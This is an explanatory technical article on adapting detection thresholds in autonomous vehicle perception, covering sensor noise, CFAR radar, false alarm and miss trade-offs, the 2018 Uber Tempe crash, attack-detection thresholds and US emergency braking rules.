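# Adjusting Perception Thresholds While an Autonomous Vehicle Drives: Sensor Noise, False Alarms and Adaptive Attackers

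## How thresholds and filters decide what a vehicle perceives

An autonomous vehicle steers and brakes based on what its sensors measure. Cameras record images, radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes, and lidar does the same with laser pulses. Software then has to decide whether a measurement shows an object, such as a pedestrian, or only empty road. It reduces the measurement to a number, such as the strength of an echo or the score a neural network gives to a shape in an image, and compares that number with a threshold, τ. If the number exceeds τ, the vehicle treats the object as real. Otherwise, it drives on as though nothing were there.

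Engineers can set these thresholds before the drive, but rain, darkness and crowded streets can then change the numbers that are compared with them, and people can change those numbers on purpose. Run-time adaptation means adjusting the thresholds while the vehicle is moving, along with the related settings of the filters that smooth measurements over time. It leaves the trained neural network unchanged. Retraining a network takes new data and new tests, whereas a threshold can change between one camera frame and the next.

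### One pedestrian through the chain

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the vehicle's software interpreted her during the last six seconds. Although the prototype's design is long out of date, the record is still useful because it traces one person through the whole chain from perception to planning to control. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, describes this chain for autonomous vehicles in general, with each module relying on the output of the one before.

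In the camera stage, a neural network draws boxes around possible objects and gives each a class label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The software keeps the boxes that score at least τ, the threshold. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares two detectors on a street scene at thresholds of 80% and 50%. At 50%, YOLOv5 detected pedestrians it had missed at 80%. Faster R-CNN reported a nonexistent pedestrian with 89% confidence at the higher threshold, and at the lower one it added a second with 57% confidence. Lowering τ doesn't help when the network never boxed the person, and *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) treats objects with no box, or with a score under 0.1, as unrecoverable at any threshold. In Tempe, according to the investigators' timeline, every classification of the pedestrian came from radar or lidar,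 and none came from the cameras.

Radar detected her first, 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Radar data begin as a dense map of reflected power over distance, speed and direction. Most systems reduce this map to a sparse set of points with a rule called constant false alarm rate (CFAR), which keeps a cell only if its power stands out from that of the surrounding cells. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that this step removes weak echoes before any later stage can use them. *STAR* (Song, Paek and Kong, 2026) trained a network to choose the points instead, and the resulting system beat the previous best on a standard radar benchmark by 5.6 points of average precision. That suggests CFAR discards useful echoes, though the system also included a new detector, which must account for part of the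 gain.

Lidar detected the woman at 5.2 seconds, as an unknown object. A lidar detector works on a cloud of points in space. Filters commonly remove faint or isolated points first, because they may be raindrops or dust. In vehicles that merge the finished detections of several sensors, another threshold determines whether two detections belong to the same object. The software projects the lidar box into the camera image and pairs it with a camera box if their overlap (the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover) exceeds the threshold τ.

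Tracking then links detections from frame to frame to estimate where a person is heading. A tracking filter predicts the next position and compares it with the measured one to get a difference called the residual. The filter treats small residuals as ordinary noise and uses them to correct the track. A test called the gate rejects measurements whose residuals are too large. Uber's software added a cruder rule that ignored an object's tracking history whenever the object changed class. The software classified the woman first as an unknown object and then as a vehicle, switched several times between the two, and then classified her as a bicycle, an unknown object and a bicycle again. After each change except the last, it predicted that she would stay where she was. The vehicle kept detecting her until the crash but did not place her fully in its path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

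A vehicle must estimate its own position to determine whether a pedestrian is in its lane. Many designs combine satellite positioning with motion sensors in a Kalman filter, which weighs predictions against measurements according to their stated uncertainty. This filter also has a gate, which rejects measurements that differ too much from the prediction. A narrow gate rejects corrupted satellite fixes but also some good ones, and losing good fixes makes the position estimate drift. Uber's vehicle used GPS only while the automated system was switching on, and afterwards matched its sensor readings to a stored map.

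The last threshold in Tempe governed the brakes. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking more abrupt than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the human operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. At 43 mph, a vehicle travels about 19 metres in one second. The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. After that second, the system began to slow the vehicle only gradually, because it was not designed to brake hard just to lessen the impact of a collision. The vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and to brake as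 hard as the system's limits allowed even when a crash was unavoidable.

Ordinary cars also have automatic emergency braking, which is still maturing. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator proposed moving the deadline for stricter systems, which must brake for pedestrians at up to 45 mph, from September 2029 to September 2031. Its administrator said this was because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

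### Two errors and the curve between them

A perception system raises a false alarm when it reports an object that isn't there, and it makes a miss when it fails to report a real one. For a system that detects attacks, a false alarm is a report of an attack that isn't happening, and a miss is a real attack that it fails to report. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, name the usual consequences: a false alarm can cause phantom braking, and a miss can leave the vehicle with no reaction to a real hazard.

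To count these errors, researchers compare a detector's boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detection, accepts a match when the overlap is at least 0.5. With TP for the pedestrians found at threshold τ and FN for those missed, the miss rate is

MR(τ) = FN / (TP + FN).

The other measure is the number of false alarms per image. Raising τ can only remove boxes, so in practice false alarms fall and misses rise. Plotting the miss rate against false alarms per image for every value of τ gives a curve, and choosing a threshold means choosing a point on it. Radar behaves the same way. *Gamma-Based Statistical Modeling for Extended Target Detection in mmWave Automotive Radar* (2025) tried four thresholds from 4 to 6 on its detection statistic, and the lowest found the most targets but also produced more false alarms.

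Lowering a detector's threshold to avoid missing pedestrians close to the car produces more false alarms. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in 44 detectors they trained. They defined close pedestrians as those clearly visible within 22 metres, their estimate of the emergency braking distance at 30 km/h. For each detector, they chose the highest threshold that kept misses in this group to a minimum, then counted "ghost detections", false alarms that had nothing to do with any pedestrian nearby. The best detector still produced 0.48 ghosts per image, or about one every two images. Seven of the 44 missed someone in the close group even with the threshold at 0.01. These counts come from single images, and a tracker would discard many of the ghosts, but a vehicle could not brake for all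 of them.

The right point on the curve depends on λ, the number of false alarms one accepts to avoid one miss. Changing the threshold only moves the vehicle along the curve, whereas a better sensor or network moves the whole curve.

### What happens when the noise doubles

The following calculation illustrates what this means for an adaptive threshold. The figures are computed from the normal distribution and do not describe any particular sensor.

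Suppose a sensor returns a number for each patch of road. Over empty road the number is noise, normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation σ. An object adds 5 to the number. The vehicle reports an object when the number exceeds τ. If Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − Φ(τ/σ) and the chance of detecting an object is 1 − Φ((τ − 5)/σ).

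| Noise σ | Threshold τ | False alarms | Object found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.135% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 3 (unchanged) | 6.7% | 84% |
| 2 | 6 (follows the noise) | 0.135% | 31% |

The threshold of 3 works well when noise is low. If the noise doubles and the threshold stays at 3, false alarms become about fifty times as frequent. A sensor that tests 100,000 patches per scan would go from 135 false alarms to about 6,700, more than any later stage could sort through. Doubling the threshold to 6 to match the noise restores the old false alarm rate exactly, but the vehicle then misses the object more than two times in three.

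Adapting the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. Doubling the noise has cut the object's height above the background from 5 standard deviations to 2.5, and no choice of τ can reverse that. To get both of the original rates at the doubled noise, the object would need a strength of 10.

Collecting more evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed objects. Suppose the vehicle keeps τ at 3 in the doubled noise but reports an object only when at least two of three frames pass the threshold. If the noise in each frame is independent, false alarms fall from 6.7% to 1.3% and detection rises from 84% to 93%. At ten frames a second, waiting for two further frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at the speed of the Tempe vehicle travels about four metres. These improvements depend on independent noise, so they may not hold if a wet lens or a person with a laser produces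 the same false signal in every frame.

### Four signals a threshold can follow

The methods in use or under study for adjusting a threshold during a drive draw on four signals.

A threshold can adapt to the local background, and CFAR in radar is the standard example. In its simplest form, described in *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025), the threshold is a constant times the average power in the neighbouring cells, so it rises and falls with the noise, as in the last row of the table. This works well where the neighbouring cells contain only noise. On a real street they also contain parked cars, guard rails and reflections that have bounced off several surfaces. According to *Accuracy- and Real-Time-Aware 4D Radar Preprocessing for Autonomous Driving Perception Systems* (2026), this is why conventional processing struggles to keep the object and drop the clutter.

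Driving conditions, such as fog, rain, darkness or a type of road absent from the training data, are a broader signal. In simulation, Vassilev and colleagues found that fog and a low sun harmed their camera models most. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews work in which a detector was tuned on one set of driving images and tested on another. At the threshold chosen for it, most of its errors were missed objects. The paper concludes that a threshold tuned once on familiar data doesn't guarantee any particular miss rate after conditions change. This is a reason to lower τ in bad conditions, so that the detector misses fewer objects. CFAR does the opposite when the background gets noisier, raising its threshold to limit false alarms.

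A filter can also use its own uncertainty to set the gate. A Kalman filter computes the likely error of each prediction. After ten seconds in a tunnel without satellite signals, the likely error has grown, so the gate should widen to accept residuals that are now normal but would have been alarming at the entrance.

The remaining signal is closeness to danger. Vassilev and colleagues required the average score of five camera models for a stop sign to reach 0.75 before the vehicle came within its stopping distance, 25.55 metres at 30 mph on dry asphalt. By their formula, with a one-second reaction time, wet asphalt roughly doubles the stopping distance, from 25.84 to 50.72 metres. They kept the 0.75 threshold fixed but said the right value depends on the manoeuvre and the setting. An adaptive rule would lower the required score as the margin before the stopping distance shrinks.

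### Random noise and deliberate attack

The noise described so far, such as rain weakening an echo, occurs without regard to where the vehicle's thresholds lie. An attacker, however, chooses a disturbance for its effect. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) defines adversarial perturbations by this intent, as perturbations crafted to defeat the system. A low average error over a million kilometres of bad weather is therefore weak evidence that the error will be low under attack.

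Some attacks hide real objects from the vehicle, which can cause a collision. In one that Modas and colleagues describe, a device floods a parking sensor with ultrasound until the real echoes no longer stand out, and the sensor misses a parked car. Other attacks make the vehicle detect objects that don't exist, typically by spoofing, which means feeding the sensor false signals that pass for real ones. These false alarms can make the vehicle stop without warning. Lowering the threshold helps against the first kind of attack but makes the second easier.

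Fooling one component does not always harm the vehicle. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers, trace how far an error spreads through the driving system. An attacker can use a laser to add a ghost car to the lidar data, but the ghost has to appear very near to trigger hard braking directly, and placing one within five metres of a modern lidar remains difficult. A moving ghost at medium range is easier to produce. Tracking filters out brief errors, but it accepts a ghost that the attacker maintains over many frames and makes it more credible to later stages. The prediction stage then extends the ghost's path into the vehicle's, and the vehicle brakes.

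Researchers also sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls somewhere in between. In most studies these labels describe knowledge of the detector, so an attacker can know every weight in a neural network and still plan as if the vehicle had no defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, including its update rule, and plans around it.

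The table above shows why that knowledge matters. Suppose an attacker can double the noise around a pedestrian. With a fixed threshold of 3, the vehicle still detects the pedestrian 84% of the time, and a burst of false alarms reveals the interference. If the threshold adjusts to the noise instead, detection falls to 31% while the false alarm rate stays at 0.135%, and the attacker can time the interference for when someone steps off the kerb.

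## Pricing false alarms and choosing the starting threshold

To judge whether a threshold is too high or too low, engineers must first state how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. If they don't, their choice of τ still implies a weighting, because every value accepts some number of false alarms for each miss it avoids. Stating the weighting first lets them set a fixed threshold, and an adaptive rule is worth its extra complexity only if it performs better than that threshold.

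### The keep rule

Let a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost λ. Suppose a detector proposes a box that is real with probability p. If the vehicle keeps the box, it pays 1 whenever the box is false, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If it drops the box, it pays λ whenever the box is real, so the expected cost is λp. Keeping the box is at least as cheap when

1 − p ≤ λp, which is the same as p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

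If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm (λ = 9), the vehicle should keep every box with at least a 0.1 chance of being real. Of ten boxes exactly at that threshold, on average nine are false and one is real, so keeping them all does as much harm as dropping them all. The threshold is 0.5 when λ = 1 and 0.01 when λ = 99.

The rule requires a probability, but a detector's confidence score usually isn't one. If only 40% of the boxes that score 0.7 contain real objects, a score of 0.7 means p = 0.4. Engineers can measure this relation on labelled images and use it to convert the threshold on p into a threshold on the score, though the relation may not hold in fog. Work on camera detectors in bad weather uses the same cost ratio.

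A single λ also averages over very different situations. A false box above the pavement does almost no harm if the vehicle ignores it, but one in the lane ahead could cause a crash at motorway speed with a lorry close behind.

### What an adaptive rule has to beat

Once the errors have prices, the keep rule settles whether a threshold should rise or fall when the noise grows. Take the sensor from the earlier example, with noise of standard deviation σ and an object that adds 5, and suppose that one patch of road in 1,000 holds an object. The odds against an object in any one patch are then 999 to 1, and the cheapest threshold is

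τ = 2.5 + (σ²/5) × ln(999/λ).

The threshold should rise with the noise if λ is below 999, because the logarithm is then positive, and fall if λ is above 999. As the measurement becomes less informative, the best decision moves towards the one that would be best without any measurement. That decision is to report an object if misses are harmful enough to outweigh the rarity of objects, and to ignore the patch otherwise.

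With λ = 9, the formula gives a threshold of 3.44 in the original noise and 6.27 in the doubled noise. The table shows the expected cost per 1,000 patches for a drive split equally between the two noise levels. Like the earlier figures, these are illustrative.

| Threshold | Cost at σ = 1 | Cost at σ = 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.44 throughout (tuned for low noise) | 0.8 | 44.6 | 22.7 |
| 5.4 throughout (best single value) | 5.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
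| 3.44, then 6.27 (follows the noise) | 0.8 | 7.5 | 4.2 |

Adaptation cuts the average cost by more than four fifths compared with a threshold tuned only for low noise, and by a little over two fifths compared with the best single threshold. The smaller reduction shows what adaptation itself adds, because a better fixed threshold would achieve the rest. A sensor that never reported anything would cost 9 per 1,000 patches, so under doubled noise even the adapted threshold is only slightly better than having no sensor.

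### From frames to hours

An error rate that looks tiny per frame can still be intolerable on the road. If a detector processes f frames a second and raises a false alarm in a fraction q of them, it produces 3,600 × f × q false alarms an hour, and the mean time between them is 1/(f × q) seconds. At 10 frames a second, one false alarm per 10,000 frames means 3.6 an hour, or one about every 17 minutes. To average one per 1,000 hours, the detector could raise only one false alarm in 36 million frames.

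False frames tend to come in runs, however. A reflection that lasts two seconds produces 20 false frames but makes the vehicle brake needlessly at most once. If every false detection lasted that long, 3.6 false frames an hour would amount to one false detection every five and a half hours. Engineers therefore need to count separate events rather than frames, at the stage where the vehicle acts on them.

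Showing that false alarms are rare takes a lot of driving. If they occur independently at a steady rate, T hours without one show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/T per hour. Showing that there are fewer than one per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

### Why most attack alarms may be false

Attacks are rare, so attack alarms are hard to trust. Suppose one driving hour in 100,000 includes an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 1% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours, it produces on average 0.99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is correct.

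In general, if a is the share of hours with an attack, d the chance of catching it and q the chance of a false alarm in any other hour, the probability that an alarm is right is

d × a / (d × a + q × (1 − a)).

Raising d from 99% to 100% barely changes the share of alarms that are right, because nearly all the alarms come from hours without an attack. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could produce only about one false alarm per 100,000 hours. At 10 frames a second, that is one in 3.6 billion frames.

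The keep rule also applies to this kind of alarm. If only one in 1,000 alarms is correct, the vehicle should act on them only if ignoring a real attack would do at least roughly 1,000 times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. Stopping in a motorway lane is unlikely to meet that condition, but disregarding one sensor for a few seconds might, provided the other sensors can cover for it.

### One threshold for each driving environment

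*Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (Boddupalli, Rao and Ray, 2021) presents a defence with this sort of response, one that does little harm when the alarm is false. In cooperative cruise control, the car ahead broadcasts its acceleration by radio, which lets the car behind follow at a gap of 0.55 seconds instead of the 1.2 seconds used in ordinary adaptive cruise control. An attacker who falsifies the broadcast can cause a collision.

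Their system, RACCON, uses a neural network trained on normal driving to predict what the following car's acceleration should be. It raises an alarm when the controller's acceleration differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. The car then discards the message and estimates the leader's acceleration from its own sensors, which the researchers assume the attacker has not touched. If the car can't find a response that is both safe and efficient, it falls back on ordinary cruise control.

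The researchers recorded about 15 minutes of driving on a simulator in each of 24 environments, combining three types of road, four types of weather, and day or night. A single network predicted about as well as networks trained separately for each environment, but the best threshold varied between environments. RACCON therefore uses one network and switches thresholds during the drive according to the map, the weather and the time of day. This is a very simple form of run-time adaptation, since the vehicle looks up a value that engineers chose beforehand.

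For a windy highway by day, Boddupalli and colleagues first looked for thresholds that caught nearly every corrupted message and ruled out those that raised false alarms on 30% or more of normal messages. They then compared the smallest bias each threshold could catch with the largest bias that has no perceptible effect on the car's safety or efficiency. That tolerable bias was 0.04 for an attack on every message, 0.1 for an attack in bursts, and 5.0 for isolated false messages. Every threshold could catch biases well below 5.0.

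| Threshold | False alarms in normal driving | Smallest constant bias caught, every message | Smallest constant bias caught, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 2.96% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.18 | 10.74% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | 11.91% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.13 | 21.2% | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.12 | 58.1% | 0 | 0 |

The chosen threshold, 0.15, has the fewest false alarms of the thresholds that catch every bias large enough to matter. An attacker can still stay below it (a stealthy attack) but should gain nothing by doing so. The method is good because it starts from the harm an attack can do and only then determines how many false alarms must be tolerated.

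The measurements behind the choice are less convincing. At a threshold of 0.13, the alarms counted as detecting a bias of zero must be false, because a zero bias changes nothing. The sudden drop in the detected bias, from 0.3 at a threshold of 0.18 to 0.01 at 0.15, probably has a similar explanation. The controller in these tests multiplies the broadcast acceleration by 0.66, so a bias of 0.01 changes the following car's acceleration by less than 0.007, far below the threshold of 0.15. Prediction errors probably caused most alarms at that bias and would have done so without an attack. A better test would measure how much more often alarms occur during an attack than in normal driving.

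The simulator data contain 100 samples a second. If a message arrives with each sample, a false alarm rate of 11.91% means about 12 false alarms a second, or 43,000 an hour. No vehicle could brake hard that often, but a false alarm in RACCON mostly just adds some computation. In a test where the attacker's bias grew steadily, RACCON kept the gap between 0.55 and 0.75 seconds. An unprotected car spent 85% of the time closer than 0.55 seconds and eventually crashed. Simply reverting to ordinary cruise control prevented the crash but left the gap above 0.75 seconds 46% of the time.

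RACCON's alarms are still poor evidence that an attack is under way. When the researchers corrupted about a quarter of the messages, thresholds between 0.1 and 0.2 caught nearly all the corrupt ones, but only 25% to 35% of the flagged messages were corrupt. Flagging every message would have made that share about 25%. If one message in 10,000 were corrupt and the false alarm rate were 11.91%, only about one in every 1,200 flagged messages would be corrupt, even if the detector caught every corrupt message.

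### Searching for a threshold offline

Instead of comparing a handful of values, engineers can let a program search for the threshold that gives a chosen false alarm rate, α. Chattopadhyay and Mitra (2018), in *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems*, describe such a search. The program simulates the system with no attacker present, so every alarm is false by construction. After each time step, it changes the threshold as follows:

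- after a false alarm, it raises τ by s × (1 − α);
- otherwise, it lowers τ by s × α.

Here s is the step size. With α = 0.01 and s = 0.1, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.099 and a quiet step lowers it by 0.001. One rise cancels 99 falls, so the threshold settles where one step in 100 produces a false alarm. The step size has to shrink as the search goes on. If it shrinks too fast, the threshold can stall before reaching the right value, and if it shrinks too slowly, the threshold keeps fluctuating. The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, as they do for s = 1/t at step t. The threshold then converges to the target value with probability 1.

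Chattopadhyay and Mitra used the search to compare attack detectors at equal false alarm rates, so that no detector looked better just because it raised more alarms. Their own detector compares estimates from different groups of sensors. Its probability of detecting an attack was up to 75% higher than an existing method's, even though that method had information about which sensors to trust. They tested the detectors on randomly generated mathematical systems rather than on vehicles.

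The search controls only the false alarm rate, and the miss rate follows from the target. Someone still has to choose that target, α, by deciding how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. A very low target also makes the search slow. At one false alarm in 36 million frames, the program would have to simulate hundreds of millions of frames to see a few.

The result also holds only for noise like that in the simulation. If the noise doubled on the road, the chosen threshold would be far too low to meet the target. Continuing the search during the drive would correct for this, but an attacker could then raise the threshold by provoking alarms.

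### Both errors on the road

In Tempe, Uber's software delayed emergency braking by one second, which the company called action suppression. This design gave a lot of weight to avoiding false alarms and little to avoiding misses, because the human operator was supposed to step in during an emergency. Misses were far more harmful than the design allowed for, because this backup was weak. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and the NTSB found that she had spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in the vehicle.

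The delay explains only part of the outcome. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, within its own limits on force and abruptness, the vehicle would have hit the pedestrian at 31 to 35 mph instead of 39 mph.

Recognising the emergency sooner and braking harder could have done much more. Volvo, which built the car, simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it left out the false alarms and misses that a real threshold has to balance. Uber's system switched off Volvo's whenever Uber's was driving the car. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the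 same frequencies.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had made testing riskier by deciding that its test cars would not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. Transport Topics reported from the board's hearing that the probable and contributing causes of the crash also included the operator's inattention, Uber's weak oversight of its operators, and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while probably impaired by drugs.

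Needless braking has its own risks, most obviously a rear-end collision. Uber's test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed unnecessary braking, so the figure cannot be used to estimate the harm false alarms cause.

Production cars face the same trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. The 2024 automatic emergency braking rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, addresses both. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), its main requirements are that a car avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent at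 least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year.

To limit false alarms, NHTSA included tests for false activation. A few runs on a test track can show whether a system brakes in a staged harmless scene, but measuring how often it brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic would take thousands of hours of driving.

Carmakers objected to the rule soon after its publication. The head of their trade association said it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make vehicles more expensive. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test, but rejected the industry's other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The association went to court in January 2025. Harris and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the case had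 been on hold since February 2025.

The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts its proposed two-year delay, which would give small manufacturers until September 2032. Perez reported that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the extension "an unnecessary delay" in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026).

NHTSA gives its reasons in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Manufacturers could lower their thresholds to pass more of these tests, at the risk of more needless braking, or improve the sensors and software. NHTSA is asking the public and the industry for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, with comments due within 60 days of the proposal's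 publication.

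## Adapting radar thresholds and lidar noise filters to the local background

Engineers usually choose a false alarm rate for a radar rather than a fixed detection threshold. A constant false alarm rate (CFAR) algorithm then calculates a separate threshold for every cell of the radar map in every scan. This is the oldest form of run-time adaptation in a vehicle, and lidar filters for snow and rain work similarly. Both methods compare a measurement with its surroundings, so both can make errors when those surroundings contain more than noise.

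### How cell-averaging CFAR sets a threshold

The simplest version, cell-averaging CFAR, goes through the radar's map of reflected power one cell at a time:

1. It picks a cell to test (the cell under test) and skips the guard cells right next to it, because a strong echo leaks into its neighbours.
2. It averages the power in M training cells just beyond the guard cells. This average is the noise estimate.
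3. It multiplies the estimate by a constant, a, to get the threshold.
4. It reports a detection if the power in the cell under test exceeds the threshold.

The multiplier depends on the wanted false alarm probability, Pfa. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* gives it as

a = M(Pfa^(−1/M) − 1).

With 16 training cells and a Pfa of 0.0001, a is 16 × (1.778 − 1), or about 12.4. A cell counts as a detection only if its power is more than about 12.4 times the estimated noise.

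Part of that multiplier is a margin for error in estimating the average noise power. The formula assumes that noise power follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding t times the average is e^(−t). If the average were known exactly, a multiplier of 9.2 would be enough, but sixteen training cells give only a rough estimate, which is sometimes too low. With 360 training cells the multiplier falls to 9.33, but a larger window is also more likely to include a parked car or a guard rail.

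The formula doesn't include the noise level, so the false alarm rate stays at one in 10,000 however strong the noise is. This holds as long as the training cells contain only noise, with the same average level as the noise in the cell under test.

### How a truck hides a pedestrian

Suppose a pedestrian stands near a truck, and the truck's echo falls into one of the 16 training cells with 100 times the power of the noise. Their average rises from 1 to (15 + 100)/16, or about 7.2, times the noise power, and the threshold rises from about 12.4 to 89 times the noise power.

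Radar engineers call this masking. If the pedestrian's echo averages 30 times the noise and fluctuates from scan to scan as noise does, the radar detects the pedestrian in about 67% of scans without the truck and about 6% with it, although the pedestrian's echo is the same in both cases. An attacker who could place a strong false echo in the right cell would get the same effect.

Large vehicles can also mask parts of themselves. *Gamma-Based Statistical Modeling for Extended Target Detection in mmWave Automotive Radar* describes how a car's echo spreads over many cells and biases the noise estimate, so that some of the car's own cells go undetected. At a range resolution of 0.35 metres, a four-metre car can cover about 11 cells in range alone, so a few guard cells will not keep its echo out of the training window.

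### Variants that ignore strong echoes

One remedy is to split the training cells into halves, one on each side of the cell under test. Smallest-of CFAR uses the half with the lower average, so a truck on one side no longer hides the pedestrian. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *CT-CFAR* that this method raises more false alarms at clutter edges, where a quiet background meets a strong one. Greatest-of CFAR uses the half with the higher average, which limits those false alarms but makes masking worse.

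Ordered-statistic CFAR, which is common in cars, sorts the training cells by power and takes the value at a chosen rank as its noise estimate. The table compares it with cell averaging for 16 training cells and a Pfa of 0.0001, with the twelfth-smallest value as the ordered-statistic estimate. The figures are for exponential noise and truck echoes 100 times as strong as the noise.

| Training cells containing the truck | Cell-averaging threshold | Typical ordered-statistic threshold |
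|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| 1 | 89 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 321 | 34 |
| 5 | 398 | 1,108 |

Ordered-statistic CFAR detects the pedestrian from the earlier example in about 59% of scans, instead of 6%, when the truck is in one cell. However, its threshold is slightly higher in clean noise, which shortens the detection range by about 3.5%. It also fails abruptly once the truck fills five cells, because the twelfth-smallest value is then a truck echo and the threshold is almost three times as high as with plain averaging. A lower rank would tolerate more truck cells, but engineers would need to know roughly how many to expect.

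Truncated methods estimate which cells to leave out. Zhu and colleagues' CT-CFAR starts with a rough estimate of the noise level and discards every cell too strong to be plausible noise. It averages the rest, corrects for the few noise peaks it discarded, and repeats until the estimate settles. It then takes the strongest detection, reconstructs the pattern that this object should leave across the map, and subtracts it before looking for the next object. This removes sidelobes, the weaker copies of a strong echo that appear in other cells.

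Zhu and colleagues simulated scenes with 20 targets and set every detector to a false alarm probability of 0.001. As the echoes grew stronger relative to the noise, sidelobes passed the thresholds of all the detectors except CT-CFAR, and their false alarms rose. CT-CFAR's false alarm rate stayed nearly constant, and it detected more targets than the others except when the echoes were very weak. It had trouble with targets one or two range cells apart. At the simulated bandwidth, a cell is about 4.4 centimetres deep, so this would hardly affect detection of a pedestrian half a metre from a truck. With 0.35-metre cells, the same pedestrian would be between one and two cells from the truck, close enough to cause trouble.

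The paper's only real measurements for CT-CFAR came from an otherwise empty classroom, with one person standing 1.5 metres from the radar. The road is a harder setting. CT-CFAR also fits a single noise level to the whole map, which gives it tens of thousands of cells to average but may suit a street poorly if the noise is much stronger in some parts of the map than in others.

Kulkarni, Reddy and Maheshwari (2025), in *KAN-powered large-target detection for automotive radar*, avoid the problem of large vehicles by testing a block of 17 by 7 cells at once. They trained a small neural network to tell blocks with a vehicle from blocks of noise, and the network reduced to a simple rule based on the share of cells below 0.1 after the block is scaled so that its strongest cell equals 1. That share was about 92% when a vehicle was present, because one reflection was much stronger than everything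 else, and about 61% in pure noise.

The rule classified 99.3% of simulated blocks correctly but only 85.9% of blocks recorded on the road. Fine-tuning on 14 recorded examples raised accuracy on the recorded blocks to 98.0%, with false alarms comparable to those of ordered-statistic CFAR set to a false-alarm rate of one in a million. The recordings showed a single model of hatchback, so they provide little evidence about trucks and none about pedestrians.

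### What interference does to range

Other cars' radars, or a jammer, can raise the background across much of the map. If the noise power rises by 6 decibels, a factor of four, CFAR multiplies its threshold by four to keep the false alarm rate constant, so an object has to return four times the power to be detected.

If the radar needs four times the echo power to detect an object, its maximum range falls by about 29%. Echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, because the signal spreads out on the way to the object and again on the way back. To return four times the power, an object therefore has to be closer by a factor of the fourth root of four, about 1.41.

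An interfering signal travels only one way, so its power falls with the square of distance. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies* (2026) uses this model to simulate interference in heavy traffic. Halving the distance to a jammer quadruples the power received from it, which reduces the radar's range by another 29% once the jammer dominates the background.

Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026), in *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, measured the effect at General Motors. They placed 15 low-power radars outdoors, 5 to 15 metres from a test radar, to imitate long-range radars 55 to 165 metres away. The noise rose by 6.5 decibels, which corresponds to a 31% loss of range under the fourth-power law. Their simulation predicted the noise to within 1.5 decibels.

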